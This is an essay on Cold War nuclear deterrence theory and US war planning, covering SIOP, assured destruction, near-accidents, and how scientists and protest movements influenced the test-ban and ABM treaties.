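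The more vulnerable a country's weapons are, the more reason its enemy has to strike first. Suppose a country would lose 100 if the enemy struck first and 60 if it struck first itself, because some of the enemy's weapons would survive and hit back. It does better to strike if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60 per cent. If the enemy's weapons are well protected, the country might lose 95 by striking first, and it should wait unless it is almost certain that an attack is coming. The enemy faces the same choice, so anything that makes one side more likely to strike gives the other more reason to strike first. Warning systems make this worse, because a country that would lose its forces on the ground has to act on weaker evidence.

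By this reasoning, a country benefits when its enemy's missiles are safe, because an enemy who can wait is less likely to launch in a panic. Weapons that can destroy missiles are more dangerous to peace than weapons that can destroy only cities. Schelling (1960) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the same reasoning could also weigh against disarmament. Suppose each missile has an even chance of destroying one on the other side. If each country has 100 missiles, a first strike leaves the victim with about 50, which is plenty for retaliation. If each has ten, it leaves about five. Deep cuts might therefore make a surprise attack more tempting, unless the remaining missiles were much harder to destroy.

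### Massive retaliation and the first integrated plan

American officers were planning to fight a war with the bomb, as Brodie had feared, though their earliest plans were smaller than people now tend to assume. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes the plan in force in early 1949, which called for the air force to drop 133 atomic bombs on 75 Soviet cities. A military panel concluded that even a perfect attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not make the Soviets surrender or stop them overrunning parts of Western Europe. The panel still recommended using the bombs early, because nothing else could do such damage so quickly.

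In January 1954 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would depend mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly", by means and at places of its own choosing. This doctrine, which became known as massive retaliation, made deterrence the centre of declared policy. Dulles hoped to deter small communist attacks around the world as well as a nuclear attack on the United States, which went further than Brodie had. Brodie and others objected that a threat to start a nuclear war over a local conflict was hard to believe.

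General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command (the air force's nuclear bomber force), had a different idea of deterrence. In a secret speech that Burr has published, LeMay said the popular view was that fear for their cities deterred enemies. He thought professional soldiers feared losing their nuclear forces. He wanted to attack 954 targets immediately, including bomber bases, control centres and weapon stores, so that the United States could impose its will and the enemy no longer could.

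The US stockpile grew to match, from 299 nuclear warheads in 1950 to 2,422 in 1955 and 18,638 in 1960, according to figures the government has since declassified. In the last year of that decade it grew by about 17 warheads a day. It peaked at 31,255 in 1967. Many of these were small weapons for battlefields or air defence, not for striking the Soviet Union itself. But the planners' methods also created demand for warheads. As intelligence improved, they added each newly found Soviet installation to the target list, and they wanted to be nearly certain of destroying it.

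Eisenhower disliked the results. In November 1958 a secret subcommittee described to him a retaliatory attack that put one weapon on every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. He said there was obviously "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure, and asked for a study of which targets would paralyse the Soviet Union most efficiently. The study led to the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, which joined the separate plans of the air force, navy and army. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes the first version, made for fiscal year 1962. If the United States had warning of a Soviet attack and struck first with everything, it would send more than 3,200 weapons to 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. If it retaliated with only the forces on high alert, it would send 1,706 weapons to 725 targets. The planners required so much damage that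 they would have used three 80-kiloton weapons on a city like Nagasaki, although one weapon of about 22 kilotons had destroyed much of Nagasaki itself.

Estimates of the dead vary with the force used and the people counted. Fred Kaplan, who saw navy files on the plan in 1981 before the navy closed them again, found that the alert force would kill 175 million Russians and Chinese and the full force 285 million. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that in June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the White House lower numbers for the full force, 108 million Soviet dead and 104 million Chinese. The Chiefs' figures were inconsistent, since they also gave the Soviet toll as 54 per cent of 217 million people, which is about 117 million. All these estimates were probably too low, because the planners habitually left out the effects of fire.

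Even inside the armed forces, many people objected to the plan. Army and navy leaders worried that fallout would harm Americans and their allies. The head of the Marine Corps, Burr reports, objected that a single list covered the whole communist bloc, including countries that might have stayed out of the war. Eisenhower said the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but it went ahead and was to take effect on 1 April 1961. On 28 March, President Kennedy told Congress that American arms would "never be used to strike the first blow in any attack".

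### McNamara's thresholds

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, wanted to make the plan less destructive and give the president more choices. In June 1962 he told a graduating class in Michigan that the aim in a nuclear war should be to destroy "the enemy's military forces, not [...] his civilian population" (McNamara, 1962, *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech*). Planners had by then divided the SIOP into five options, some of which spared cities. Sparing cities made less difference than it sounds, because military targets were so numerous and so close to where people lived. One insider called the options "five choices for massive retaliation". In 1962 the Pentagon estimated that a strike on military targets alone, using weapons that exploded at ground level, would kill 55 million Soviet people.

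The speech alarmed people who thought talk of limited nuclear war made war more likely. McNamara also had a budget problem, because a strategy of destroying Soviet weapons gave the air force a reason to ask for more missiles whenever the Soviets built some. He needed a limit on the missile force, and he based it on assured destruction, the ability to absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker as a functioning society.

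Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked on the numbers in McNamara's Pentagon, later explained how officials defined this. They settled on 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of Soviet industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises their calculations for warheads equivalent to one megaton each:

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
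|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 per cent (about 37 million people) | 59 per cent |
| 200 | 21 per cent | 72 per cent |

Beyond that, each extra warhead added less destruction. McNamara's figures put numbers on the diminishing returns that Brodie had described in 1946. But the thresholds were McNamara's judgment, and no study of Soviet leaders had shown that they would risk losing 15 per cent of their people but not 21 per cent. An earlier version had set the threshold at 30 per cent of the population. Even that would have taken only a few hundred delivered warheads, at a time when the United States had about 30,000.

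McNamara used assured destruction to decide how many missiles to buy, and much less to decide where to aim them. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction* (2018) describes a Joint Staff review of the war plan's guidance from June 1964. Soviet nuclear forces were still the first priority, and planners were supposed to achieve a 95 per cent chance of severely damaging them. Cities were a "secondary concern". Planners also had to set aside a "secure retaliatory force", mainly submarines, to destroy cities whatever else happened. The plan therefore reflected Wohlstetter's concern with survival, but it kept the older aim of disarming the enemy, which Schelling thought dangerous.

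The same year, President Johnson approved secret instructions that gave senior commanders independent authority similar to what Brodie had wanted for his commander. They could order an all-out attack if nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil and nobody could reach the president or his successors. The attack would cover the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc except Yugoslavia, although relations between China and the Soviet Union had already broken down. Brodie had not suggested striking countries that had stayed out of the war. Johnson did not remove the requirement to strike the whole bloc until 1968.

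In April 1966 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was still trying to work out what McNamara's policy was. In *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1966), he asked his staff to collect all the "fragmented" quotations from the secretary and combine them into a single account.

### How long did the ideas take?

| Idea | First statement | Declared policy | War plan |
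|---|---|---|---|
| Forces exist to avert war by threatening retaliation | Brodie, 1946 | Dulles, 1954 | Retaliatory options in 1961, alongside a pre-emptive one |
| Retaliatory forces must survive a first strike | RAND basing study, early 1950s; Wohlstetter in public, 1958 | Kennedy, 1961 | "Secure retaliatory force" by 1964 |
| Spare cities at first | RAND analysts, 1950s | McNamara, 1962 | Separate options from 1962, still hugely destructive |
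| Enough weapons for assured destruction, and no more | McNamara's Pentagon, 1963 to 1964 | 1965 | Limited the number of missiles but left target priorities much as they were |

Brodie's central idea took eight years to reach declared policy and fifteen to reach an integrated plan, and even then only in part. Later ideas moved faster, mostly because the people who proposed them worked for the government or advised it. Ideas that would have taken targets away from the planners took longer. By 1974 the government was publicly moving towards limited nuclear strikes, and a U.S. congressional hearing soon afterwards described this as a shift away from mutual assured destruction. But the overall structure of the attack options changed little until the late 1970s, and Burr finds that planners in Nebraska produced plans without reference to some presidential guidance until the mid-1980s. Few civilians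 could notice this because few could see the plans.

These dates show the order of events but not what caused them. Dulles wanted a cheap defence, so he would have had reason to threaten retaliation even without Brodie's writing. The navy approved Polaris submarines before Wohlstetter published his paper. Its analysts had concluded that a nuclear submarine was the only missile launcher certain to survive in small numbers, and the navy also wanted a share of the nuclear mission. The clearest case of direct influence is McNamara's staff, where RAND analysts, including Enthoven, took jobs and applied their own methods.

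### Did the bomb change how states behave?

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia, developed Brodie's argument into a general theory in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Once two rivals both have a second-strike capability, neither can win a war without suffering unacceptable damage, even if it has more weapons. Jervis expected such rivals to avoid war, have few serious crises and mostly leave the existing division of territory alone. He also expected them to have little reason to keep competing for a military edge. He knew that the superpowers had kept competing anyway, and thought their officials were applying pre-nuclear ideas to weapons that had made those ideas obsolete.

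Keir Lieber and Daryl Press dispute this in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They argue that governments had good reasons to compete, because it is hard to build forces that can survive a first strike, and forces that are safe today may become vulnerable when the enemy gets more accurate missiles or better sensors. Brendan Green makes a related case in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), which concentrates on the 1970s. He finds that American officials believed the nuclear balance could shift, and used both new weapons and arms talks to steer the competition towards areas where American technology was better. One such area was tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were noisier than American ones.

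The records of the early 1960s support parts of both accounts. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that a pre-emptive American attack would severely damage only 42 per cent of Soviet long-range nuclear forces. *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara* (1961), written by their chairman that month, lists among their objectives keeping enough power after a nuclear exchange "to impose our will upon the enemy". *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (National Security Archive, 2014) reports that a July briefing for Kennedy described a hypothetical Soviet surprise attack in 1963 that killed 48 to 71 million Americans outright. By September 1963 another general was telling Kennedy that the United States could do nothing to avoid unacceptable damage. Yet nine months later Soviet nuclear forces were still at the top of the target list.

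Jervis would call that confusion, but it is sensible to want to destroy enemy missiles even if one cannot destroy them all, because each one destroyed might save a city. The 1964 guidance referred to limiting damage "to the maximum extent practicable", which one can try to do without believing in victory. The real disagreement is over whether the lives this might save in a war were worth the added fear it caused in peacetime, and the planners of 1964 could not measure either.

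Lieber, Press and Green give the better account of what governments built, but Jervis better explains how leaders behaved when war seemed close. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and some of Kennedy's military advisers wanted to attack the missile sites. Kennedy chose a blockade and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. American superiority may have made Khrushchev back down, as some historians think, but it did not make Kennedy feel safe enough to order an attack.

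### Deterrence or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. People who credit deterrence point out that the United States and the Soviet Union fought through allies, and blockaded and threatened each other, but never went to war with each other directly. The political scientist John Mueller argues that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to prevent another even without nuclear weapons, and that neither superpower wanted to conquer the other. His claim is hard to test because there was no Cold War without nuclear weapons to compare with the real one.

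Neither of these explanations covers a war that nobody intended. Schelling (1960) complained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that analysts had left accidental war to novelists, who had been more explicit about how it might begin. Declassified documents and participants' memories have since provided better evidence.

| Date | What happened | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1962 | American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface near Cuba. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. | An officer aboard recalled that the captain ordered the torpedo made ready and that Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him. Other veterans dispute how close he came. |
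| 9 November 1979 | A training scenario appeared on live American warning computers as a large Soviet missile attack. | Satellites and radars showed no missiles. |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty computer chip produced American warnings of missile launches, in numbers that kept changing. | Again, the sensors showed nothing. |
| 26 September 1983 | A new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would hardly start with five. |

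This list could be evidence that the safeguards worked. The two American alarms lasted only minutes because operators could check them against other sensors, and no president came close to ordering a launch. Governments also learned from some of the scares, adding locks to weapons and setting up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. But Scott Sagan found in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that American nuclear forces had more dangerous accidents than officials admitted, that safety devices sometimes caused new problems, and that the organisations involved had reasons to hide their mistakes.

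Counting incidents cannot settle this, and neither can counting the years without a nuclear war. Nobody knows how likely each incident was to end in war, and some incidents may never have been disclosed.

Deterrence and luck are also less separate than the usual argument suggests. Fear of retaliation gave leaders a strong reason not to start a war, and probably made officers more willing to doubt an alarm. But to make the threat believable, both countries kept weapons ready to fire quickly, and the Americans kept an option to fire first on warning, so a false alarm was more dangerous than it needed to be. Petrov had time to think partly because he was only one step in a longer chain. The officers of B-59, however, were out of contact with Moscow, in a hot submarine with little air and explosions going off around the hull. By the surviving account, their captain thought the war might already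 have begun.

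## Did later appeals bring about arms control?

Scares like the one aboard B-59 gave leaders their own reasons to want limits on nuclear weapons, so it is hard to tell how much those limits owed to the scientists and protesters who had been asking for them. Between 1963 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the open air, restricted missile defences, scrapped a class of missiles and agreed to cut their long-range forces. People outside government had asked for all of these measures beforehand, along with many others that never happened.

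### What would count as influence?

Appeals tend to come in tense years, when governments have other reasons to act, so they can look effective even if they have no effect. Suppose there are 100 years, 40 of them tense and 60 quiet, and experts appeal in 30 of the tense years and 10 of the quiet ones. The government ignores the experts, but it changes its policy in half of all tense years and a tenth of all quiet ones, whether or not there is an appeal. It therefore acts in 16 of the 40 years with an appeal (40 per cent) and 10 of the 60 years without one (about 17 per cent). Someone who compared only these rates would wrongly conclude that appeals more than doubled the chance of action.

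Leaders also choose their experts. Until late 1957, President Eisenhower heard mostly from Lewis Strauss and Edward Teller, who opposed a ban on nuclear tests. He then set up a new science committee, and several of its members favored a ban. They may have persuaded him, or he may have wanted advisers who shared a view he was already forming. People also forget appeals that fail, such as the 1952 proposal to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test.

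Four kinds of evidence would help to show that an appeal had an effect:

1. **Access.** The people who made the decision read the appeal or met its supporters.
2. **Timing.** They did so before they made up their minds.
3. **Content.** Distinctive details of the request turn up in the policy.
4. **Rival causes.** Cost, military interest, alliance politics and the leader's existing beliefs do not explain the decision by themselves.

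If an appeal reached officials before they acted, that shows only that it could have worked. A match between the appeal's content and the resulting policy is better evidence, especially if they share a detail that officials were unlikely to think of on their own. Ruling out other causes is the hardest part, because a government nearly always has several reasons for what it does. By this test, we can credit Einstein's 1939 letter with the small uranium committee but not the Manhattan Project.

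### Fallout and the first test-ban talks

Fallout made nuclear testing a public issue. Within weeks of the Castle Bravo test in March 1954, the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. One of the Japanese fishermen caught in the fallout died that September. Scientists were also finding strontium-90, a product of fission, in milk. The body treats it much like calcium, so it ends up in children's bones, and people who had no opinion on nuclear strategy could object to that.

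The best-known appeal of the period was the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Bertrand Russell drafted and published in July 1955. Einstein had signed it that April, days before his death, and nine other scientists also signed. The manifesto warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, but it did not ask for a test ban. It asked governments to admit that they could not achieve their aims through a world war, and scientists from both sides to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two scientists did so in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the meetings that followed took the village's name.

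Participants in the Pugwash conferences were supposed to speak only for themselves. In practice, the Chinese government controlled its delegation, the Soviet authorities and the Communist Party left Czechoslovak scientists no independence, and some Americans kept in close touch with the White House (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). These ties made Pugwash less independent than its founders wanted but probably more useful, because participants could expect their remarks to reach officials at home.

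The chemist Linus Pauling made a more public appeal. In January 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, for an international agreement to stop nuclear testing. Reference works such as EBSCO's commonly say the petition contributed to the later treaty. It did add to the pressure for one, but so did Nehru, the Japanese public, the Soviet government's proposals and new groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE).

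Eisenhower was open to arms control but not drawn to limits on nuclear testing. Knopf's *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), which sums up his earlier research, concludes that American and foreign protest together made the administration put testing at the top of its agenda. There is some direct evidence for this in what officials told each other. *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (Peace and Health Blog, 2023) reports that John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, warned Eisenhower that "the slight military gains" from more tests would be "outweighed by the political losses". Dulles was taking protest into account when he weighed further tests, which is more convincing evidence of its influence than the fact that a policy followed a protest.

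The newly formed President's Science Advisory Committee made a test ban look practical. Its first members included Hans Bethe, Isidor Rabi and Herbert York, who had been on different sides over the hydrogen bomb or had changed their minds about it. A panel under Bethe advised in early 1958 that a monitoring network could detect most tests. On 31 March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop testing if others did. Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides first work out whether anyone could verify a ban.

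The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The American delegates included James Fisk and Robert Bacher, both members of Eisenhower's committee. The experts agreed on a network of 160 to 170 detection posts on land and about ten on ships. They thought it could identify most explosions down to about five kilotons, with inspectors visiting the sites of doubtful ones. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations opened that autumn. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped testing by early November.

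The experts had based much of their estimate for underground explosions on one American test. Data from further tests that October suggested that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than they had thought. When the American government announced this in January 1959, the Soviets took it as bad faith. Then a physicist at RAND calculated that a test in a large, deep cavern might produce a seismic signal 300 times weaker. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) says that opponents of a ban made exaggerated claims about such caverns, and an American experiment in a salt cavity in 1966 reduced the signal by a factor of only about 70. But in 1959 nobody could prove the claims were exaggerated, so experts who disliked the ban had given officials a respectable reason to refuse one.

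### The treaty of 1963

The moratorium lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union broke it on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and set off a bomb of about 50 megatons that October. The United States resumed testing within weeks of the first Soviet explosion. At the time of the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments were still arguing about how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

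Pugwash clearly influenced these talks. At its London meeting in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists made the unusual suggestion of placing sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes," on each other's territory to reduce the need for inspectors. In December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations, along with two or three inspections a year. Kennedy still wanted eight to ten inspections, and later seven, and the talks stalled over the difference.

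Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and the co-chairman of SANE, then carried messages between the two leaders. He saw Kennedy in November 1962, and Khrushchev that December and the following April. Khrushchev complained that he had talked his colleagues into three inspections because he believed the Americans would accept that number. Informal conversations between American and Soviet negotiators had partly caused this misunderstanding, so private channels could do harm as well as good. Cousins told Kennedy that Khrushchev felt cheated, and urged him to make a fresh start with a speech. On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would meet in Moscow and that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere.

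Wittner says in *Looking Back* that Cousins played a "critical role" in bringing about the treaty. Cousins had access to both men at the right time, and the speech did what he had suggested. But Kennedy had other reasons to want a treaty. In 1961 he had offered to stop atmospheric tests, he feared that China would soon have a bomb, and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was pressing him for an agreement. Cousins may well have brought the talks forward by some months, but it is less likely that the treaty depended on him.

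The negotiators in Moscow avoided the inspection problem by banning tests only where countries could detect them from outside each other's borders. The treaty that the three foreign ministers signed on 5 August banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Eisenhower had proposed the same basic bargain four years earlier, in April 1959, as a partial ban on atmospheric tests, and Khrushchev had turned it down. Khrushchev became willing to accept it after the Cuban missile crisis and an open quarrel with China.

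The treaty therefore did much more to address parents' worries about fallout, which fell sharply, than to meet Pauling's request for an end to testing. The United States carried out most of its thousand or so tests after 1963. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had made a vigorous underground testing programme one of their conditions for supporting the treaty in the Senate, which approved it by 80 votes to 19. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Much of the movement faded once the visible harm had gone. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* reports that the treaty helped convince many people that the danger had passed.

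### How missile defence came to look dangerous

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a better test of whether experts can change what governments believe, because it rested on the idea, odd to most people, that defending yourself against missiles could make war more likely. The treaty limited each country to two defensive sites, with 100 interceptors at each.

If each side has 1,000 warheads, a defence that can stop 100 makes little difference against a full attack, because 900 get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys all but 100 of the enemy's warheads, the defence can stop the whole retaliation. Such a defence is most useful to a side that strikes first, so the other side has to plan for a first strike and build more missiles. This follows from Wohlstetter's and Schelling's reasoning about second-strike capability.

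Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces how this reasoning came to shape a treaty. He credits an epistemic community, a network of experts whom governments consult and who share causal beliefs and policy aims. In the definition he uses, the members also share standards for judging whether a claim is true, which distinguishes them from people who only share an opinion. Adler's article appeared in a special journal issue that Haas (1992) opened with *Introduction*, and much of the later research on epistemic communities starts from there.

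Adler traces the idea from the American strategists and physicists who worked it out in the 1950s to the American government, which chose it as a basis for negotiation, and then to the Soviet Union. The network was small and well connected. According to Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023), a Harvard-MIT seminar on arms control in about 1960 included Schelling, McGeorge Bundy, Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger. Bundy and Wiesner were in the White House a year later, and Kissinger ran the talks that produced the treaty, so they did not have to appeal to the government from outside.

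The Soviets took longer to persuade. In late 1958 Western experts went to a conference on surprise attack expecting, in a phrase Adler quotes, to "convince the Easterners by logical argument". They came home without an agreement. In 1967 Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told President Johnson and McNamara that offensive weapons were the immoral ones. Meanwhile American scientists at Pugwash and in a smaller offshoot, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, kept arguing that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Evangelista and colleagues note that even the Soviet scientists at Pugwash did not accept this at first.

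In September 1972 the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, reported to his academy that several Pugwash proposals had later become international agreements. Evangelista lists the ones he named: the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaties on seabed and biological weapons, the ABM Treaty and the first agreement on strategic arms. But Millionshchikov was writing to justify further government support for his group. His report shows that a senior Soviet scientist thought his superiors would find this claim plausible, not that the Politburo signed the ABM Treaty because of Pugwash.

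Both governments had other reasons to sign. Missile defences were expensive and worked badly, and in August 1969 the American system survived in the Senate only on a tied vote. The Soviets feared American technology. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful treaties have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty saw it variously as a step towards disarmament, a source of stability or a way to gain an advantage. On that view, the two governments did not have to agree on the treaty's purpose to sign it.

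*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) makes a similar objection about a later agreement, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range forces. The treaty's preamble mentions strengthening strategic stability, but each government used its own version of stability to promote the cuts it wanted, so the shared wording is poor evidence that they shared a belief. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes, so the belief also did not last on the American side.

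Adler's account is still convincing on why governments signed a treaty. Cost and poor technology gave them a reason not to build defences, but they could have chosen not to build them without a treaty. Only the idea that each side's defences threatened the other explains why they bound themselves. Adler also describes his experts as several factions that mostly agreed on whom they opposed. They did not need to share a single view, as long as the government picked the faction whose idea it could use.

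### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan declined, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and the Soviets did not test again until February 1987.

The physicist Evgeny Velikhov had become one of Gorbachev's advisers after travelling to Britain with him in December 1984. In October 1985 Velikhov suggested that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions, without waiting for governments. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had been working independently on a similar plan, which he proposed at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov got government approval over a weekend.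 American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their instruments on 9 July and began to set up three stations around the main Soviet test site.

They wanted to show that high-frequency vibrations could reveal a small test even during an earthquake. Von Hippel and colleagues give an example from September 1979, when a station in Norway recorded a distant earthquake and a half-kiloton Soviet test at about the same time. Between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations a second, the recording shows only the earthquake. Between 3.2 and 5.2, the earthquake almost disappears and the explosion stands out as a narrow spike. Instruments closer to a test site pick up more of these fast vibrations, because rock absorbs them over long distances.

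This is the strongest case of influence in the period. Velikhov could reach Gorbachev, and the request came before the decision. The decision was also distinctive, because it let a private American group run seismic stations beside a secret test site after the Soviet Union had refused foreign inspectors for forty years. The usual alternative explanations are weak. Gorbachev needed to save money, but he could have done so by testing less. Soviet officers had nothing to gain from foreign instruments. A propaganda motive is more plausible, although a government that wanted only propaganda could have stopped at the announcement.

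It is harder to show that scientists caused the moratorium itself. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista (1999) uses Russian archives and interviews to argue that networks of scientists, doctors and activists influenced Soviet policy on testing, missile defence and conventional forces. Abrams (2001), reviewing the book, finds the argument powerful and says that such people were at least part of the reason for the moratorium. But notes of a 1994 conversation with Evangelista (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*) record that the Soviet archives held less than one might hope. Much of the evidence comes from participants, who have an understandable interest in having mattered. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran also took part, so they have the same interest.

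Their effect on Washington was slower. In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure to stop American tests above one kiloton as long as the Soviets did the same. The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The United States signed a treaty banning all tests in 1996 but has never ratified it.

*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) offers an explanation for this difference. It was hard to get a hearing in the Soviet system, but someone who convinced the leader had done most of what was needed to change policy. American scientists could speak to anyone, but so could their opponents. When Soviet politics became more open after 1989, the disarmament network was freer to campaign but less able to get its policies adopted.

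The same circle of scientists also had failures. In July 1989 Velikhov borrowed a Soviet cruiser carrying a nuclear-armed missile, and a neutron detector on a helicopter picked up the warhead from 70 metres away. The Soviets hoped to show that a treaty could cover cruise missiles on ships, which American negotiators had called unverifiable. The 1991 treaty still left these missiles out, and the two governments only exchanged declarations about them. Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland showed how to estimate a reactor's past plutonium production from trace elements in its graphite. An American laboratory confirmed that the method works, but no arms-control agreement uses it.

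An idea from outside government had more success. In October 1991, as the Soviet economy was collapsing, Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist who studied uranium markets, suggested to a Soviet atomic energy official at a workshop in Washington that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The resulting deal turned 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads into fuel. It earned Russia roughly $17 billion and supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations between 1993 and 2013. Russia needed money and would have wanted to sell something anyway, but Neff came up with this particular plan.

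### What protest achieved

While these scientists worked with a few officials, the nuclear freeze movement tried to get the public to demand arms control. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The idea spread through churches, town meetings and state ballots. On 12 June 1982 about a million people rallied in New York.

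The two countries never agreed to a freeze. Knopf argues that the movement nevertheless led Reagan, who had meant to modernise American forces before holding serious talks, to start negotiating sooner and to hurry his officials to prepare proposals. Talks on long-range missiles opened seventeen days after the New York rally, but Reagan had announced his proposal in May, before the rally took place. The rally therefore cannot have prompted the proposal, though the movement's growth over the previous year might have.

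Knopf's earlier work combined detailed case studies with a statistical test of when the United States chose to enter strategic arms talks. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) found that protest was a significant source of these decisions, allowing for other factors. The test is useful because it includes periods when the United States made no such decision, which case studies tend to skip. But there were only a few such decisions. Protest also rises when people are frightened, which is when leaders have most reason to negotiate anyway, so a statistical method can only partly separate the effect of protest from leaders' other reasons.

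In the case studies, protest helped bring governments into negotiations and sometimes determined the subject, but it had little effect on the terms once serious bargaining began. Once there was a treaty, supporters could help again by winning votes in the Senate. The test ban fits this pattern well. Protesters made testing the main issue, the governments fell back on a bargain from 1959, and groups such as SANE campaigned for ratification.

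Lawrence Wittner makes the largest claims for protest. In *The Power of Protest*, he writes that a history of nuclear restraint without the disarmament movement would be like a history of civil rights laws without the civil rights movement. His three-volume history uses government and activist records from many countries to show that officials followed the movement closely and feared it. According to a Wilson Center summary of one of his talks, he credits public pressure with Truman's interest in the Baruch Plan, the 1958 moratorium, the 1963 treaty and Reagan's "zero option", a proposal to remove all American and Soviet medium-range missiles.

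The claim about 1958 is well supported, but the one about the Baruch Plan is much weaker, since James Byrnes had turned to international control for his own diplomatic reasons. The claim about the zero option falls between the two. Huge crowds in Western Europe protested against the new American missiles, and Reagan's advisers wanted a response to them. But NATO had already promised in 1979 to negotiate while it prepared to deploy the missiles, and some officials liked the zero option because they expected Moscow to reject it, which it did. The missiles arrived in late 1983 despite the protests. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap them only in 1987, after Gorbachev had stopped demanding limits on American missile defence as a precondition.

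The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) objects that disarmament activism affects democracies far more than dictatorships, so it could weaken one side. Soviet citizens could not hold mass protests in Red Square to demand fewer missiles. The objection is fair for campaigns that ask only their own government to disarm, but the freeze called for both sides to stop together. By 1989 a movement in Kazakhstan was also holding mass protests against Soviet tests, and the republic's president closed the test site in August 1991. For most of the Cold War, though, pressure for restraint within the Soviet Union came from scientists who could telephone the leadership, rather than from protesters.

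Protest also does not explain the ABM Treaty very well. Local campaigns in the late 1960s, which Knopf also studied, opposed interceptor bases near American cities. But by Wittner's account the wider disarmament movement shrank between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, so mass pressure for disarmament was low when this treaty, which depended most on expert ideas, was signed.

### Learning, and failing to listen

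Leaders can also learn from events. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, looked for changes in what American and Soviet officials believed about five subjects: the weapons' destructive power, problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the design of deterrent forces. He found that officials had learned more about some subjects than others, and that agreements both reflected what the two sides had learned and helped them learn more. For example, the two governments set up the hotline in 1963 after messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban crisis, a problem leaders could see without a petition.

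Knopf separates learning facts from drawing conclusions. Everyone could learn how much damage a hydrogen bomb does, but some people concluded from this that countries must abolish the bomb, others that each side needed forces that could survive an attack, and others that superiority was worth having. Experts therefore had more room to influence what people concluded than what they knew. Knopf speculates that protest may have helped indirectly by making leaders spend time on the subject, but he calls such activism neither necessary nor sufficient.

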